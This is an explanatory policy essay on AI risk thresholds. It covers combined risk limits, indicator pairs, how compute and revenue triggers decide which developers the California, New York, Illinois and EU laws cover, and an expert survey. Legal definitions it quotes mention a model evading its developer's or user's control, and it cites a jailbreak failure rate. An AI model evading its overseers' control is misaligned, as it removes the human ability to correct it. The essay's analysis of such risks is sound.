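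A quantified limit would deal with several of the problems above. The developer could compare the strictness of its thresholds in biology and cybersecurity, include combined attacks, and limit the total risk instead of each part. It might set the total at 0.1% a year and allow most of that risk to come from cybersecurity if the other domains were very safe. This rule is compensatory, but it trades the same harm from different causes, which is easier to defend than trading ammonia against temperature.

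Koessler and colleagues don't recommend basing release decisions directly on risk estimates yet, because the estimates are too unreliable. They suggest that developers use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, proposes translating a tolerable level of risk into pairs of indicators. A *key risk indicator*, such as a model's score on a hacking test, measures the danger. A *key control indicator*, such as the share of attacks the safeguards stop, measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator has to reach a matching one.

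An invented example shows how a pair works. For small risks, the chance of a severe attack in a year is roughly:

risk = attempts × chance of success with the model's help × share of attempts the safeguards miss

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of succeeding if the model helps, and the safeguards miss 5% of them. The risk is 20 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1% a year. To reduce it to 0.1%, the safeguards must miss no more than 0.5% of attempts. If the next model raises the chance of success fourfold, to 4%, the maximum miss rate falls by the same factor, to 0.125%.

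This is more informative than a single threshold followed by a list of safeguards. It also shows how much a refusal rate can establish. If Astra's 8.5% failure rate on jailbreaks applied here, the other safeguards would have to stop about 94% of what got past the refusals to bring the rate down to 0.5%. The jailbreaks are a deliberately hard test, so ordinary attackers may succeed less often, but persistent ones can try many times.

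### Are the probabilities too uncertain?

One objection is that nobody knows what numbers to put into the formula. Engineers have tested aircraft parts and recorded decades of flights, so aviation regulators can require that a catastrophic failure be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. There is no comparable record of terrorists using AI models.

The inputs to this calculation are too uncertain to give a useful result. Suppose there could be between 2 and 200 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% to 10% chance of success. With safeguards that miss 0.5% of attempts, the estimated annual risk ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A limit of 1 in 1,000 falls well within that range, so the calculation can't show whether the model meets it. A developer that wanted to release the model would be tempted to choose the lower figures. EPA declined to adopt its combined index for acid rain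 partly because of similar doubts.

Using the most pessimistic figures avoids that temptation and would require safeguards to miss no more than 1 attempt in 20,000. But a well-studied domain would have a narrower range and an easier target, so the binding limit might come from the domain with the poorest evidence instead of the most dangerous one. Reference doses for chemicals have the same problem.

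Capability thresholds don't avoid these uncertainties. When OpenAI decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it must have some idea of how many people would try to misuse the model and how many would succeed. Leaving those figures out makes the decision look less arbitrary, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. Some conclusions hold even when the figures are very rough. If two domains face the same attackers and depend on the same monitor, uncertainty about the attackers and the monitor affects both domains equally, so the developer can still estimate which is riskier.

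OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, relies less on numbers. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings surprises. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. At each stage it considers whether the protections together are sufficient. A safety case can address shared monitors and combined attacks in words when nobody has a usable number for them.

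For now, the proposal by Koessler and colleagues seems the most workable. A developer can keep a separate gate for each domain, use rough estimates to check whether some gates are far stricter than others, and publish the estimates with their ranges. It should also set a target for the safeguards before it knows the results, which OpenAI didn't do for Astra. These steps don't determine how much total risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide that, and a severe event would harm people beyond the developer's customers and competitors.

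## Choosing the indicators that bring an AI developer under the law

A legislature that wants to limit the risks of AI first has to decide which developers its law covers. Most of the dangerous models won't exist until after the law has passed, so the legislature picks indicators that developers can check for themselves instead of listing models. The main indicators are the amount of computation used to train a model (*training compute*) and the developer's revenue. Whether the law covers developers who meet both thresholds or either one can matter more than where the legislature sets each threshold.

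### Four developers

Suppose a law has one threshold for compute and one for revenue.

| Developer | Compute | Revenue | Covered if either is high | Covered if both are high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an established AI company | High | High | Yes | Yes |
| B, a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet | High | Low | Yes | No |
| C, a large software company that trains small models | Low | High | Yes | No |
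| D, a small company that trains small models | Low | Low | No | No |

The "either" rule covers three of the four developers, and the "both" rule covers one. With a third indicator, such as the number of users, there are eight combinations of high and low. An "any of the three" rule covers seven of them, and an "all three" rule still covers one.

As with any trigger, adding an indicator with "or" can only widen the law's protection, and adding one with "and" can only narrow it. For example, if a law covers developers with high compute, an amendment that also requires them to have many users can only exempt developers, though it can easily seem in a debate to take an extra risk into account.

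### Three American states

California's SB 53, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses compute alone to determine which developers have its lighter duties, and both compute and revenue to determine which have its heavier ones. A *frontier developer* trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including both the original run and later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

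Developers A and B must publish a basic report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only A must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. C and D have none of these duties.

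The legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A committee of the California State Assembly added the revenue test, originally $100 million, to spare smaller start-ups. According to a later Assembly analysis, further amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day, and that it might then need to pass another law.

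Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. A developer with little revenue could have a model as good at hacking as a high-revenue developer's. Revenue also lags, so a company whose revenue rises from $100 million last year to $2 billion this year doesn't count as "large" until next year.

New York changed its indicators after passing its law, the RAISE Act. An earlier text from the New York State Senate defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also included any model made by distillation from such a model, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. In the version the governor first signed, a distilled model counted if its compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. A developer was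 "large" if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models.

The 2026 amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* widened the definition of a frontier model by removing the cost condition and narrowed it by removing the distillation clause. It also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. If B had spent $300 million on training and earned nothing, it would have been a large developer under the first version but would not be one now.

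The amended law still requires B to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. But the main penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, covers only large frontier developers. If B failed to report, the state would need another law to punish it. The first version had allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

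Illinois copied this design in its SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law uses the same compute threshold and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the same $500 million revenue test. It adds an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first such requirement in the United States. Such an expensive requirement is easier to justify when the law covers only developers that meet both tests, because that exempts those that would struggle to pay for it.

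These laws also combine criteria with "and" and "or" when they define harm. In California and New York, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. If a hacker directed a model step by step through an attack that did $5 billion of damage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because a human supervised it.

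### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, puts a model in this category if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

The Act uses compute as evidence for the first condition. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can contest this, but under the Commission's 2025 guidelines it bears the burden of showing from the model's capabilities that the model doesn't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

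For the second condition, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists them as the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its reach in the European market and its number of registered users. The Act doesn't specify how many criteria a model has to meet or how much each one counts. The Commission weighs them all and makes an overall judgement.

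A and B are therefore presumed to be covered but can argue for an exemption, while C and D are covered only if the Commission decides to include them. This reflects the danger better than the American rule does, since C's small model might have millions of users or be unusually capable, but C can't be sure in advance whether the law will apply to it.

California's legislature put more weight on predictability. SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions every year and favor tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets these criteria well, but developers can't test a model's capabilities before training it. The department can only advise the legislature, whereas the Commission can itself amend the EU threshold and add other indicators as the technology changes, through a procedure called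 a delegated act.

### Why compute is a weak stand-in for risk

Legislators chose compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls compute an imperfect proxy that is at best an initial filter. Any compute threshold may miss small models with dangerous abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large, harmless ones.

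Both errors tend to grow with time. If the compute needed for a given level of hacking ability halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2028. The state laws would then no longer apply to it, because they cover only models above 10²⁶. Meanwhile, Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier by then.

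Distillation is a more direct way to stay under the threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text for a model with 10 billion. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, and training one takes roughly six. Generating the text therefore takes about 2 × 10²³ operations, and training the small model on it takes about 0.6 × 10²³. Even if the regulator counts both, the total is under 3% of the EU's threshold and about 0.3% of the American one. The small model may have acquired much of the large one's knowledge, but this total leaves out the compute that produced that knowledge, which was used to train the large model.

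Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run the model. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw in a program on each attempt, 20 independent attempts raise the chance of finding it at least once to 88%, with no change in training compute. A customer may be the one paying for the extra attempts, so the developer might not know how capable the model becomes in practice.

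*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public consultation that raised similar doubts. Of 45 participants, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and 14 thought compute thresholds could quickly become outdated. But 19 valued compute because it lets regulators identify models before development or deployment. Only three thought a compute threshold was sufficient alone, while 26 wanted to combine it with other thresholds.

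They suggested adding thresholds for capabilities, the probability and severity of harm, the number of users, the model's autonomy, and the setting in which people use it. The Frontier Model Forum also describes an *outcome-based threshold*. The developer starts from an intolerable outcome, works out scenarios that could lead to it, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of them.

Proposals to "supplement" compute need to specify whether they mean "and" or "or". A law that covers only models with high compute *and* a dangerous score on a capability test spares the large harmless models but still misses the distilled one. A law that requires only one *or* the other catches the distilled model too, but only if somebody tests small models, and testing all of them would be expensive. The EU has a version of each. A developer can remove a harmless large model from the category by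 successfully contesting the presumption, and the Commission can add a dangerous small one by decision.

Catching small dangerous models is more urgent than exempting large harmless ones, because a small dangerous model that the law misses may never be examined, while covering a large harmless one means some reports and tests for its developer. A legislature could limit the expense of testing small models by requiring tests only for those that seem most likely to be dangerous, such as models distilled from one the law already covers. The first version of New York's law had a somewhat similar clause, which an amendment later removed.

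### What a covered developer has to do

Once the EU law covers a model, its developer has to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories must consider four risks (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation) and look for others.

For each risk, the signatory sets its own acceptance criteria. These are normally measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The signatory then applies the criteria with a safety margin, to allow for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

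The Code also requires a judgement of overall risk, which accounts for moderate risks that add up across domains. A signatory may proceed only if it judges both the individual risks and their total acceptable. For example, a model that exactly meets a limit of 0.1% a year for each of the four named risks would still fail an overall limit of 0.3% a year.

The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk and no formula for combining risks, and leaves the signatory to describe and justify its own method. A developer could therefore argue that the overall risk is acceptable whenever each individual risk is. Judging the overall risk would then add nothing to judging each risk separately, unless the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, rejected the argument.

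The state laws require less. A large frontier developer in California or New York has to describe how it defines its capability thresholds and what safeguards it applies, but neither law sets a limit on risk. In New York, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. This makes once-voluntary promises enforceable, but it also means a developer runs less risk of a fine if its promises are vague.

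These laws have little enforcement history to judge them by. California's has applied only since January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois start in January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until August 2026.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Besides the consultation, Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people from government, business, academia and civil society, and 166 (43.8%) took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows their average ratings for the statements about who should set thresholds for advanced AI.

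| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents rated leaving thresholds to AI companies alone lowest of the survey's 98 statements. Yet the state laws do much the same with capability thresholds, since they specify which developers must have them but let each developer decide what they are. Respondents gave the two highest average ratings to making thresholds verifiable by outsiders (1.56) and to concern about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds (1.54).

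Respondents agreed less about what to base the thresholds on. For risk thresholds, they gave almost equal, moderate support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). For capability thresholds, they preferred models of how a threat could lead to harm (1.05) to uplift trials (0.61). Of those asked, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

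Respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and gave weaker support to using it to select models for further scrutiny (0.68). Private-sector respondents leaned against using it for selection (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). The size of this gap is uncertain because at most 36 respondents worked in the private sector. Its direction is unsurprising, since the extra scrutiny would fall on companies.

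The survey has other weaknesses. Many invitations went to an existing network of OECD policy experts, and nobody asked respondents directly whether thresholds were a good idea. The survey also predates the first models that developers treated as having crossed their most serious thresholds.

Respondents favoured separate limits for separate harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22), and rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). But on average they were neutral about whether unreliable risk estimates are a reason not to automatically block a model that exceeds a limit (0.00).
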